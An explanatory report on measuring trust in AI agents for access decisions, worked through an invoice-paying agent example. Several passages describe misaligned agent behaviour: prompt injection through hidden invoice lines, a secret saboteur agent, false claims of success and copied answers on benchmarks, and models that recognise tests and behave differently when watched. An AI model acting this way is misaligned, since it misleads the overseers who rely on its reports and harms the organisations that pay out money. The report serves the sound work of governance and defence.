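# Using measured trust in AI agents for access control, governance and accountability

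## Trust, trustworthiness, risk and authority

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Organisations use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers, monitor networks and handle money, and each of these jobs requires access to something the organisation wants to protect. Each time an agent requests an action, a person, or software following that person's rules, must decide whether to allow it. One proposal is to measure how far the organisation can trust the agent and use the resulting number, a trust score, in the decision.

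Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models, defines an agent broadly as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) add that agents act with limited human supervision.

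Unlike older automation, an agent does not follow steps that a programmer wrote out in advance. It receives an instruction, fetches further material in the light of that instruction, processes it and may then act. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do. That question is still open. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses to the concept paper, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.)

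### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the company's purchase records and requests a payment. Of the 400 payments it has made so far, 2 were wrong. Each automated payment saves €8 of staff time. When a payment is wrong, the company loses the full amount.

These figures give an observed error rate of 0.5% and a total saving of €3,200, but they do not show whether the agent has been worth having. The company is €2,200 ahead if the two wrong payments were for €500 each, but €6,800 behind if they were for €5,000 each. A count of successes and failures leaves out the size of the failures, and so does any score based only on that count.

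### From request to decision

Suppose the agent now requests a payment of €640. In the design that Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out for NIST, the request does not go straight to the payment system. It takes this path:

1. The request arrives at the enforcement point, which stands in front of the payment system and which every request must pass. The enforcement point forwards it for a decision.
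2. The policy engine makes the authorization decision. It combines the company's rules with other information, such as the condition of the machine that sent the request, and it logs the result.
3. A component called the policy administrator turns the decision into commands. For an approval, it issues any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open the connection. For a refusal, it instructs the enforcement point to close it.
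4. The enforcement point monitors the connection while it lasts and then ends it. The policy engine can also revoke an approval midway.

Some systems run the policy engine and the policy administrator as one service, so the path can be shortened to agent, enforcement point, policy engine. Rose and colleagues' design covers people, applications and other non-human requesters, though it was not written specifically for AI agents. NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 working implementations of it from commercially available technology.

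The position of the enforcement point matters because it affects how much an agent can do after a single check. Rose and colleagues compare it with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area then counts as trusted. An agent that logs in once and then works freely inside the accounts system is trusted in much the same way. Zero trust architecture, a security design in which an earlier login earns no further access by itself, moves the check as close as possible to the resource, so that payment 401 can get its own decision.

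Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization is the decision whether that agent may take a particular action on a particular resource. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain the outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not they are legally liable. An authenticated agent can still be refused authorization. A payment that the policy engine approved under its rules can still be a mistake, and someone at the company will have to answer for it.

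Many people give an agent their own login details, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about the comments on the concept paper. This practice undermines authentication, authorization and logging. If an accounts clerk shares a login with an agent, the system identifies the agent's payment requests as the clerk's, the policy engine applies the clerk's permissions, and the log attributes the payments to the clerk, who may never have seen them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the user or system that operates it.

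Adding a human approver does not necessarily repair accountability. People who face constant approval requests get used to clicking "allow" to keep the work moving, so the log records the name of someone who did not judge whether the request should be approved.

### Where the terms come apart

Trustworthiness is how reliably an agent does what it should in a stated task and setting. Trust is the willingness of a person or system to rely on the agent. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and gives misdiagnosis as an example of what follows when people rely on a system that does not deserve it. The risk of an action is the probability of a harmful outcome together with the size of the harm. Authority is what the organisation permits the agent to do, and an authorization decision applies that permission to one request.

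The words "in a stated task and setting" matter because the 398 correct payments are evidence about paying the kinds of invoice the agent has already handled, but very little evidence about whether it could negotiate a supply contract.

Computational trust, the attempt to express trust as a number that software can use, goes back to *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. Researchers were then building groups of cooperating programs and generally assumed that the programs would behave well. Marsh expected this assumption to fail outside the laboratory. In his scheme, one agent's trust in another is a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence. The number can also depend on the situation. For example, Marsh might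 trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

Marsh quantified trust in the strict sense, meaning the attitude of the agent that relies on another. In his scheme, an optimist bases its trust in a partner on its best past experience with that partner, a pessimist on its worst and a realist on the average. Three agents with identical histories can therefore hold three different trust values for the same partner. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because the partner may be a stranger or have a mixed record.

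The company with the invoice agent instead wants its score to estimate how reliable the agent is. It has to compute this from trust signals, which are observations that bear on trustworthiness, such as a test result, a refused request or a completed task. These signals can mislead. Marsh opens with the example of a stranger who offers to mend a broken-down car. Most drivers would accept quickly if he wore garage overalls, but would ask a lot of questions if he wore jeans. The overalls are some evidence of skill, but someone without the skill could wear them too.

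An agent can be trustworthy without being trusted. If the finance manager still checks every invoice by hand, the company loses the €8 saving, even though the agent may be trustworthy at this task. Anthropic describes a similar gap on a large scale as a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. In Claude Code, its coding agent, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was about 42 minutes in early 2026. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that one of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

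Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is loose. One figure measures how long the model ran, while the other measures how long a person would take to do the same task. METR also tested models where mistakes had no real consequences, and its estimate allows for failure half the time. An agent that got half its invoices wrong would be capable in some sense, but no company should give it access to a bank account.

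Claude Code users' habits are better evidence that trust changes separately from trustworthiness. Newer users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Both groups used the same product, so much of the difference probably lies in the users, although some may only have been changing a default setting they disliked. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they kept watching it even as they relied on it more.

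An **unreliable agent with wide permissions** can do much more damage. Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains a hidden line directing the agent to pay into a different bank account. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. If the attack works, the agent is no longer trustworthy, but its identity and permissions haven't changed. A policy engine that checks only identity and permissions will therefore approve the payment.

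Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, describe a mismatch between trust and authorization. They argue that security designers long treated authorization as a stand-in for trust because they expected a program with permission to behave predictably. Agents break that expectation. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, and the text it reads can switch it from one to the other.

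Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that testing in advance cannot fully close the gap. It rests on the halting problem, the result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. They derive from this that no checker can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The result does not rule out checks on particular agents, and an enforcement point can still block a forbidden attempt when it happens. Blocking does not help with the fraudulent invoice, though, because the agent has permission to pay invoices.

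Governments share this concern. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on AI agents. According to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance includes scenarios in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

**A trusted agent and a very dangerous action.** At the observed error rate of 0.5%, an invoice for €200 carries an expected loss of €1, against a saving of €8. An invoice for €20,000 carries an expected loss of €100, and the saving is still €8. The agent is no less trustworthy when it requests the larger payment, and the manager may trust it just as much, but the risk is a hundred times greater. The risk may be even greater than this calculation suggests, because if nearly all of the 400 payments were small, the company does not know the agent's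 error rate on large ones.

A trust value therefore means little until someone applies it to a particular action. Marsh compared trust with a threshold that rises with perceived risk. Shi and colleagues divide trust by risk and use the result to determine whether the agent proceeds, a human decides or the system refuses.

Anthropic's figures show that autonomy and potential harm can differ widely in practice. The company had its model Claude rate nearly a million individual tool uses for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, whereas retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The risk scale measures how bad the consequences could be but not how likely they are, so it covers only half of risk as defined above. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but the invoice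 agent's wrong payments would belong to this group.

### Four uses for a score

The company could use a trust score for its invoice agent in four ways:

- To decide single requests. The policy engine could weigh the score against the amount when the agent requests the €640 payment.
- To set an autonomy level, which is a defined amount of authority the agent may use without human approval. The company might let the agent pay invoices up to a certain sum unaided, and raise or lower that sum as its record develops.
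- To support accountability. After a wrong payment, the score at the time would bear on whether the finance manager had good reason to rely on the agent.
- To support an audit. If the company keeps an audit record, a stored account of each decision and its grounds, an auditor could later check which signals went into the score and whether the policy engine followed the rules.

A trust score is useful for deciding access requests and autonomy levels only if it predicts what the agent will do next. Accountability and audit require only a record of the score at the time and the evidence behind it, but companies can easily neglect to keep one.

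## How a trust score is built and what it measures

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest trust score estimates how often an agent will succeed from how often it has succeeded so far. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a version that several current systems still use. They designed it for online marketplaces, where strangers trade and then rate each other. If r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones, the score is

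(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A trader with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The invoice agent, with 398 correct payments and 2 wrong ones, scores 399/402, or about 0.993.

The extra 1 and 2 come from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The score is the average of this curve. Before any evidence arrives, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so the curve is flat and a new agent starts at 0.5. Each outcome changes the curve and its average. One correct payment raises the score only to 0.67, even though the agent's raw success rate is 100%. After 400 payments, the extra numbers barely affect the score.

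An average doesn't show how wide the curve is. An agent with 3 successes and no failures scores 0.8, and so does an agent with 79 successes and 19 failures. The second agent's record is good evidence that it fails about one time in five, but there is almost no evidence of how often the first one fails. A company that stores only the score can't tell them apart, so it should store r and s as well.

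Jøsang and Ismail also let high-value transactions count for more, so that a trader cannot earn a high rating from trivial sales. Suppose the invoice agent's 398 correct payments averaged €200, its two wrong ones were for €5,000 each, and each €1,000 counts as one observation. The score falls from 0.993 to 0.88. It now estimates the share of money paid correctly, which is closer to what the company cares about. But a single €5,000 payment counts as five observations, so the curve looks narrower than the evidence justifies.

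Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tried the method in repeated negotiations among five AI agents, one of which had the secret goal of making the talks fail. After each negotiation, every agent reported its good and bad observations of the others, and the formula turned the counts of these into scores. The scores exposed the saboteur in every condition tested. However, they raised the rate of agreement only when the agents also received explicit guidance on how to use them, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

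### Adding up different signals

Counting works when each outcome is clearly good or bad. An organisation usually has other signals too, such as complaints from users or departures from an agent's normal behaviour, and it may want to combine them. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, use a weighted sum:

T = αB + βR + γH + δC

B is recent behaviour, R is reputation among peers, H is historical performance and C is compliance with policies and regulations. The four weights add up to 1, and each organisation can set its own. The system calculates B by comparing each of the agent's latest actions with the action it expected and averaging the similarity. An unusual but correct action can therefore lower an agent's score, as might happen the first time the invoice agent refuses a fraudulent invoice.

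The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a high score on one component can offset a dangerously low score on another. Suppose two invoice agents have the component scores below. The compliance score is the share of cases in which the agent got a second confirmation after a supplier's bank details changed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Reputation | 0.85 | 1.00 |
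| History | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Total, all weights 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Total, compliance 0.4, others 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Total, compliance 0.1, others 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

With equal weights the agents tie, although Agent B skips the check in 60% of the cases where fraud is most likely. Both would pass Huang and colleagues' sample access rule, which requires a score above 0.8. A heavier weight on compliance makes Agent B fail that rule, and a lighter one makes it score higher than Agent A. The formula doesn't specify which weights to use. Choosing them means deciding how much one quality should make up for a lack of another, and no amount of good reputation makes up for skipping a check on bank details.

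The components can also overlap. Recent behaviour and history both draw on the agent's past payments, so a company that gives each a weight of 0.25 has in effect based half the score on one record. Differences in scale also cause problems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry of ratings for AI agents, points out that an average describes a single property only if all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.

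### Capping the total

One remedy is to let a critical failure limit the total score. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, does this with a score from 0 to 100. The software reads the record of a finished task, including the agent's plan, tool calls and final answer, and scores ten components. Instruction integrity (whether the agent's instructions still match what the user wanted) and tool correctness (whether the tools returned the right information) have the largest weights, at 0.15 each. Security, which covers resistance to six kinds of attack, has a weight of only 0.08.

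Under AgentAudit's weights alone, an agent that scored 100 on nine components and 0 on security would get a total of 92. To prevent this, AgentAudit caps the total at 30 whenever security, execution integrity or tool faithfulness scores 29.9 or less. Execution integrity measures whether the agent took the expected steps, and tool faithfulness measures whether its answer matches what the tools returned.

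Because of the cap, a tenth of a point in one component can decide the result, and for several components the score depends partly on another AI model's judgement. If the other nine components are perfect, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while a security score of 29.9 gives a total of 30. The cap also leaves out instruction integrity, even though this component is meant to show whether an injected instruction took over the task. A score of 0 for instruction integrity lowers the total by only 15 points unless the security score drops too, as it should when an injection succeeds.

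Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, and their results show how averaging across tasks can again hide critical failures. GPT-5 scored between 90 and 99 on seven tasks. It scored 30, the capped value, on a jailbreak (a user's attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules) and on an email task with hidden instructions, which closely resembles the fraudulent invoice. Its mean over the nine tasks was 80.6. Someone who saw only the mean would take GPT-5 for a fairly good agent and miss both critical failures.

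These results are too weak to rank the models. Each model attempted each task once, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every attempt and also came first, with a mean score of 95.1. Some of the output is also inconsistent. AgentAudit labelled Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour on the email task "unsafe compliance", which means the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, but gave that behaviour a score of 91. It applied the same label to two models on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the weights.

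Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety out of the average altogether. Their overall score is the mean of three dimensions: consistency (whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with faults and rewordings) and predictability (whether its confidence matches its results). They report safety separately as

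1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where severity runs from 0 to 1. The reason they give is that violations are rare and sometimes catastrophic, so an average would bury them. A separate number can still look reassuring, though. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 0.5% of its tasks gets a safety score of 0.995. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, to which good results elsewhere make no difference. This matters for an agent that handles money, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer-service tests.

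### How scores age

An agent's behaviour can change, so a score should depend more on recent evidence than on old evidence. Several methods do this, and they treat an idle agent very differently.

Huang and colleagues reduce the score itself as time passes:

T(t + Δt) = T(t) × e^(−λΔt)

λ sets the speed of the decay, which is meant to stop a good history from hiding current misbehaviour. Suppose λ is 0.01 per day and the company stops using its invoice agent, which has a score of 0.993. The score drops below 0.8 after 22 days and is about 0.03 after a year. The agent has made no mistakes in that time, but its score matches that of an agent that gets almost everything wrong.

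*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, reduces the weight of existing evidence without changing the average. It multiplies both parameters of the beta distribution by the same factor. The invoice agent's parameters are 399 and 3. If they are reduced to a tenth, 39.9 and 0.3, the score is still 0.993, but new evidence changes it much more. One wrong payment would lower it to 0.968, compared with 0.990 without the reduction.

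This second method estimates reliability better. The company has learned nothing bad about the idle agent, but it has less reason to rely on what it knew, because suppliers, invoice formats and fraud methods may have changed. An unused agent with access to a bank account is also a security risk. A score that falls towards zero would eventually shut the agent out, but the company could do the same by setting an expiry date on its access, which would leave the estimate of reliability intact.

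Jøsang and Ismail use a third method, in which the stored counts shrink each time a new outcome arrives, so an idle agent keeps its score. This method also caps the score. If the counts shrink by 1% with each payment, r can never exceed 100, so even a perfect agent cannot score above 101/102, or 0.990. Without forgetting, the invoice agent scores 0.993 despite its two mistakes. A company that shrinks the counts by 1% per payment and requires a score of 0.995 will never approve any agent.

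Current systems mix these ideas. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where AI agents rate the services and tools they use. Cairn combines a beta model that decays over time with a correction for scores based on little evidence.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A trust score is calibrated if about 90% of the requests that score about 0.9 turn out well, and likewise for other scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well a score separates requests that will succeed from those that will fail.

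A company can check calibration with its own records. It groups past requests by their score at the time and compares each group's score with the share that went well. Without this check, a weighted total of 0.85 cannot be read as a probability of success, because requests with that total might succeed 70% or 99.9% of the time.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for individual decisions. Suppose the company gives every invoice the agent's overall score of 0.993. That score is almost perfectly calibrated, since 99.5% of the payments were correct, but it cannot discriminate between the two wrong payments and the rest because they all have the same score. The Brier score, a common measure of both calibration and discrimination, does not reveal this problem. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Here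 it is 0.005, which looks excellent only because failures are rare.

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in 15 models by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's average confidence could therefore match its average accuracy even though its confidence in particular answers gives a company little help in finding the wrong ones.

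### What 400 payments can show

An agent with a true error rate above the observed 0.5% could easily have had so few failures by luck. The standard calculation gives the highest true rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing two failures or fewer, which is about 1.6%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is no higher than that.

The record is compatible with an error rate of either 0.5% or 1.6%, and this difference is large enough to reverse a decision. At 0.5%, the expected loss on the €640 payment is €3.20, well below the €8 that automation saves. At 1.6%, the expected loss is about €10, and the company would do better to have someone check the invoice.

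A flawless record is also limited evidence of a low error rate. If all 400 payments had been correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would need about 3,000 consecutive error-free payments.

The problem gets worse when the company divides the record into categories. Suppose only five of the 400 invoices were for more than €10,000, and the agent paid all five correctly. The beta formula gives the agent a score of 0.86 on large invoices, but its true error rate on them could be as high as 45%.

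All these figures hold only if the payments are independent and the error rate stays the same. Prompt injection violates both conditions. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it again on the next invoice, so failures would come together after a long run of successes.

### Passed tests that do not hold up

Evidence from live use builds up slowly, so a company may want to add test results. Any formula that counts successes then depends on whether the agent really succeeded in the tests it passed.

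Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined this for two benchmarks, using 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional assignments, and 66 from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. On each benchmark they studied five agents and put the recorded results through four checks:

1. They ran the benchmark's own grading program again on the saved output, to see whether it gave the same result.
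2. They traced where each value in the answer came from. A value could come from a computation or a source the agent had read, or the agent could have typed it in with nothing behind it.
3. They compared the agent's claim of success with the outcome of the new grading.
4. They used five runs of the task to see whether the result stayed the same.

Most recorded passes failed at least one of the four checks. On Agents' Last Exam, where the full comparison covered 50 of the 108 tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

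One of the rejected passes was on a medical task in which the agent GPT-5.6 Sol had to annotate genetic variants. It got full marks, and the new grading confirmed them, but the agent had copied the answer from the task description instead of computing it. In five further runs, it passed three times and failed twice.

On Agents' Last Exam, most rejected passes failed the new grading or had answers without a traceable source. On Terminal-Bench, the main reason for rejection was instability, as 68 of the 180 passes changed to a failure in at least one of the five runs.

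Some of these rejections reflect limits of the method more than faults in the agents. Ten of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam were rejected automatically because Sediqin and colleagues could not run the grading program offline. Excluding those ten, 25.7% of the remaining passes cleared all four checks. The stability check also produces inconsistent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave varying results on 25% of tasks in one round of repeated runs and on 46% in another, although the second set of tasks was drawn from the first. An answer without a traceable source does not prove that the agent meant to cheat.

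The overall finding does not depend much on AI judges. On Terminal-Bench, 90 of the 104 rejections came from the new grading and the repeated runs, the two checks that use no model judgement at the point of decision. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five fails this strict standard, but a company that lets an agent make payments should want at least the consistency it requires.

The definition of success can change a trust score a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, which gives a beta score of 0.71. If only the 27 passes that cleared every check count as successes, the score is 0.41, though that is probably too low an estimate of what the agent can do.

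The third check matters for live records too. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made confirmed false claims of success on 55 of 97 tasks. Newer models did much better, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made only 4. Still, a company that counts a payment as successful because the agent said it was lets the agent influence its own score. Bank statements and suppliers' confirmations are safer sources.

### A new model under an old name

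The beta formula assumes that an agent has a fixed probability of success, which becomes clearer as its record grows. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) state this assumption explicitly. Jøsang and Ismail also assumed that participants could not change identity, since a trader with a bad rating could otherwise start again under a new name. AI agents raise the opposite problem, because an operator can replace the model behind the invoice agent while the agent keeps its name, its credentials and the score of 0.993 that the old model produced.

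A newer model is often better, but not in every respect. The share of Terminal-Bench passes that cleared all of Sediqin and colleagues' checks rose from 47% for Claude Opus 5 to 57% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on Agents' Last Exam, the newer model's results varied on 38% of the repeated tasks, compared with 22% for the older model. The samples are small, and chance could explain either difference. A company that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the old score still applies, or even that the new model will score at least as high.

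Changes to the prompt can also matter. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and success rates fell much more for some models than for others. Most models still performed well when the tools' format changed, for example through renamed fields or different date formats. This suggests that a small edit to the invoice agent's instructions could undermine the validity of its score more than a new data format would, although the tests covered only some of the changes that happen in practice and did not include giving an agent a new tool. If the invoice agent becomes able to edit suppliers' bank details, its old record contains no evidence about how it will use that ability.

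The cautious approach is to store the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every outcome, and to start a new count when any of them changes. Resetting the score to 0.5 each time would discard useful evidence, so a company might carry over the old counts at a discount, as *Deliberative Curation* does with older evidence. There is no formula for the size of the discount. The best way to estimate it is to run the new version on old invoices with payments switched off and compare the results, although this again relies on a test.

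### Models that recognise tests

A score from tests predicts live behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It measured success as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

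This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to take their examples of real use from public sources, which may not resemble the traffic that a particular company's agents handle.

Whether recognising a test changes how models behave is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but when researchers added such remarks to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, the answers changed little or not at all. Other experiments did find an effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to make it less inclined to treat a situation as a test, and the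 model then misbehaved more in some cases. The same paper notes that counting explicit remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

Training may make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

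For the invoice agent, how much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A model that misreads a blurred digit will probably do so both in tests and in live use, so tests remain good evidence about such mistakes. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent will follow the rules when it has a reason not to, because recognising a test could then change its behaviour. Tests can also make an agent look worse than it would be in live use. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that nothing real will happen.

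Suppose a vendor offers the company results from 1,000 tests that the same agent passed. If they count as much as live payments, the score rises from 0.993 to 0.998, and the highest plausible error rate falls from 1.6% to about 0.45%. Even at that rate, the €640 payment would be worth automating. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may add nothing, which would leave the highest plausible error rate at 1.6%. Nobody has measured where a given agent falls between these two cases, so the company should count test results and live results separately. It could avoid the problem by using only live results, but it would then have to let the agent make payments before it had a score.

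## Using a trust score to allow or refuse a request

### Risk-adaptive access control

Using a number to decide who gets access predates AI agents and comes from the handling of state secrets. In the traditional US system, each document has a level such as Secret or Top Secret, each reader has a clearance, and comparing the two determines whether the reader gets access. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed this system for the Department of Defense and found it too rigid. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reports that some military users had begun to avoid the system altogether, for example by treating drone footage from Iraq as unclassified and protecting it with improvised procedures.

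JASON proposed that the government decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year, a number that has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The government would then share more information until the risk reached that level. The panel also wanted to judge each transaction instead of each document. One of its examples, quoted in The Washington Times (2004), is that showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing the same person a paper copy. Secrecy News pointed out that the panel did not analyse what might stop agencies from adopting such a system.

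Three years later, *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) turned the idea into formulas. Its approach, risk-adaptive access control, bases each decision on an estimate of risk, defined as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. The system refuses any request whose risk is above a hard boundary and allows any request below a lower, soft boundary. Between the two, it allows the request but takes a precaution, such as closer auditing or deducting the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. Managers later compare what each user achieved with how much of the budget they used.

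To estimate the probability that a reader will leak a document, Cheng and colleagues first calculate a "temptation index":

TI = a^(ol − sl) / (m − ol)

Here ol is the document's sensitivity, sl is the reader's clearance, a is a constant greater than 1, and m is a level of sensitivity at which a machine should no longer make the decision. An S-shaped curve then converts the index into a probability:

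P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid)))

where k sets the steepness of the curve and mid is the index at which the probability is 50%.

If a = 10, m = 5 and the reader has clearance 3, documents at levels 2, 3 and 4 have indices of about 0.03, 0.5 and 10. With k = 3 and mid = 1, the estimated probabilities of a leak are 5%, 18% and nearly 100%. Raising mid to 2 cuts the middle estimate from 18% to 1.1%, and nothing in the method shows which value of mid is right. Cheng and colleagues concede that these probabilities are guesses, but reply that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour and that theirs is at least explicit. That seems a fair defence of writing the numbers down, but it gives no reason to believe a particular number. The company with the invoice agent is in a better position because it can count the agent's failures.

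*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, a later analysis, warns that a malicious user may do damage before precautions like those in the middle band take effect. For example, closer auditing would reveal a fraudulent payment only after the money had gone. The budget also doesn't count requests below the soft boundary, so someone could split a theft into small enough requests to avoid using any of it.

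### The trust algorithm in zero trust architecture

In Rose and colleagues' design for NIST, the policy engine makes its decisions with a "trust algorithm". The algorithm's inputs are the request, the requester's identity and privileges, the condition of the requester's machine, the resource's requirements and reports of current threats. An organisation that builds such an algorithm has two main choices to make.

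The policy engine can decide on a request using criteria or a score. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition the organisation has set for the resource. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted values from different sources and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the policy engine refuses the request or grants less than the requester asked for, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. A weakness of the score-based algorithm, as of any weighted sum, is that good values elsewhere can make up for a failed check.

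The organisation must also decide whether to evaluate each request on its own or against the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, an algorithm that tracks history may raise an alert, but one that evaluates each request on its own may not, because the officer has permission to open each record. Rose and colleagues prefer using history where the infrastructure allows it, and say that a score combined with history adapts faster than rules that administrators have to edit.

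An agent's normal pattern is harder to define than a personnel officer's, since one instruction can change it. If the finance manager asks the invoice agent to clear a backlog, 100 invoices in a day may be right. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that sets limits for each task instead of each agent, based on records of similar tasks and the user's request. A scheduling task might come with permission to use calendar tools, a limit of 17,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a rule that email may go only to the address the user authorised. A monitor with fixed rules then checks every tool call and keeps a running total of calls, changes and tokens. This handles the backlog if the company has cleared one before, but the first backlog would probably still look like an attack.

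Rose and colleagues also warn that a new system will need a "tuning" period, during which it refuses requests it should approve and administrators adjust the criteria, weights and thresholds. They leave the length of this period to the organisation. For payments, tuning could easily make the system too lenient. A supplier the agent fails to pay will complain within days, while a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed for months, so most early feedback will support a lower threshold.

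### A threshold from expected loss

Rose and colleagues let each organisation set its own thresholds. For payments, the company can derive one. It should let the agent pay an invoice if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit:

p × L < b

where p is the probability that the payment is wrong, L is the amount the company would lose and b is the €8 it saves by not having a clerk handle the invoice. The largest payment it should allow is therefore b / p, and the answer depends heavily on which estimate of p it uses.

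| Estimate of p | p | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score after 398 correct payments and 2 wrong ones | 0.75% | about €1,070 |
| Upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence | 1.57% | about €510 |
| New model, with no record carried over | 50% | €16 |

The first estimate is higher than the observed error rate of 0.5% because of the extra 1 and 2 in the beta formula. The €640 payment passes under the first estimate and fails under the second. The choice between them depends on how cautious the company wants to be.

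The same inequality gives the score an agent needs for a payment of a given size:

T > 1 − b / L

A €200 payment requires a score above 0.96, a €640 payment one above 0.9875, and a €20,000 payment one above 0.9996. This is a concrete version of Marsh's idea that the threshold for trust should rise with risk. Common thresholds are low by comparison. A fixed threshold of 0.8, the value in Huang and colleagues' sample rule, would make sense here only for payments below €40.

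Under this formula, a new agent's limit starts at €16 and, if it makes no mistakes, rises by €8 with each payment, so it needs 123 correct payments before it may pay €1,000. By then it will have paid many small invoices but few large ones, which may be harder to pay correctly.

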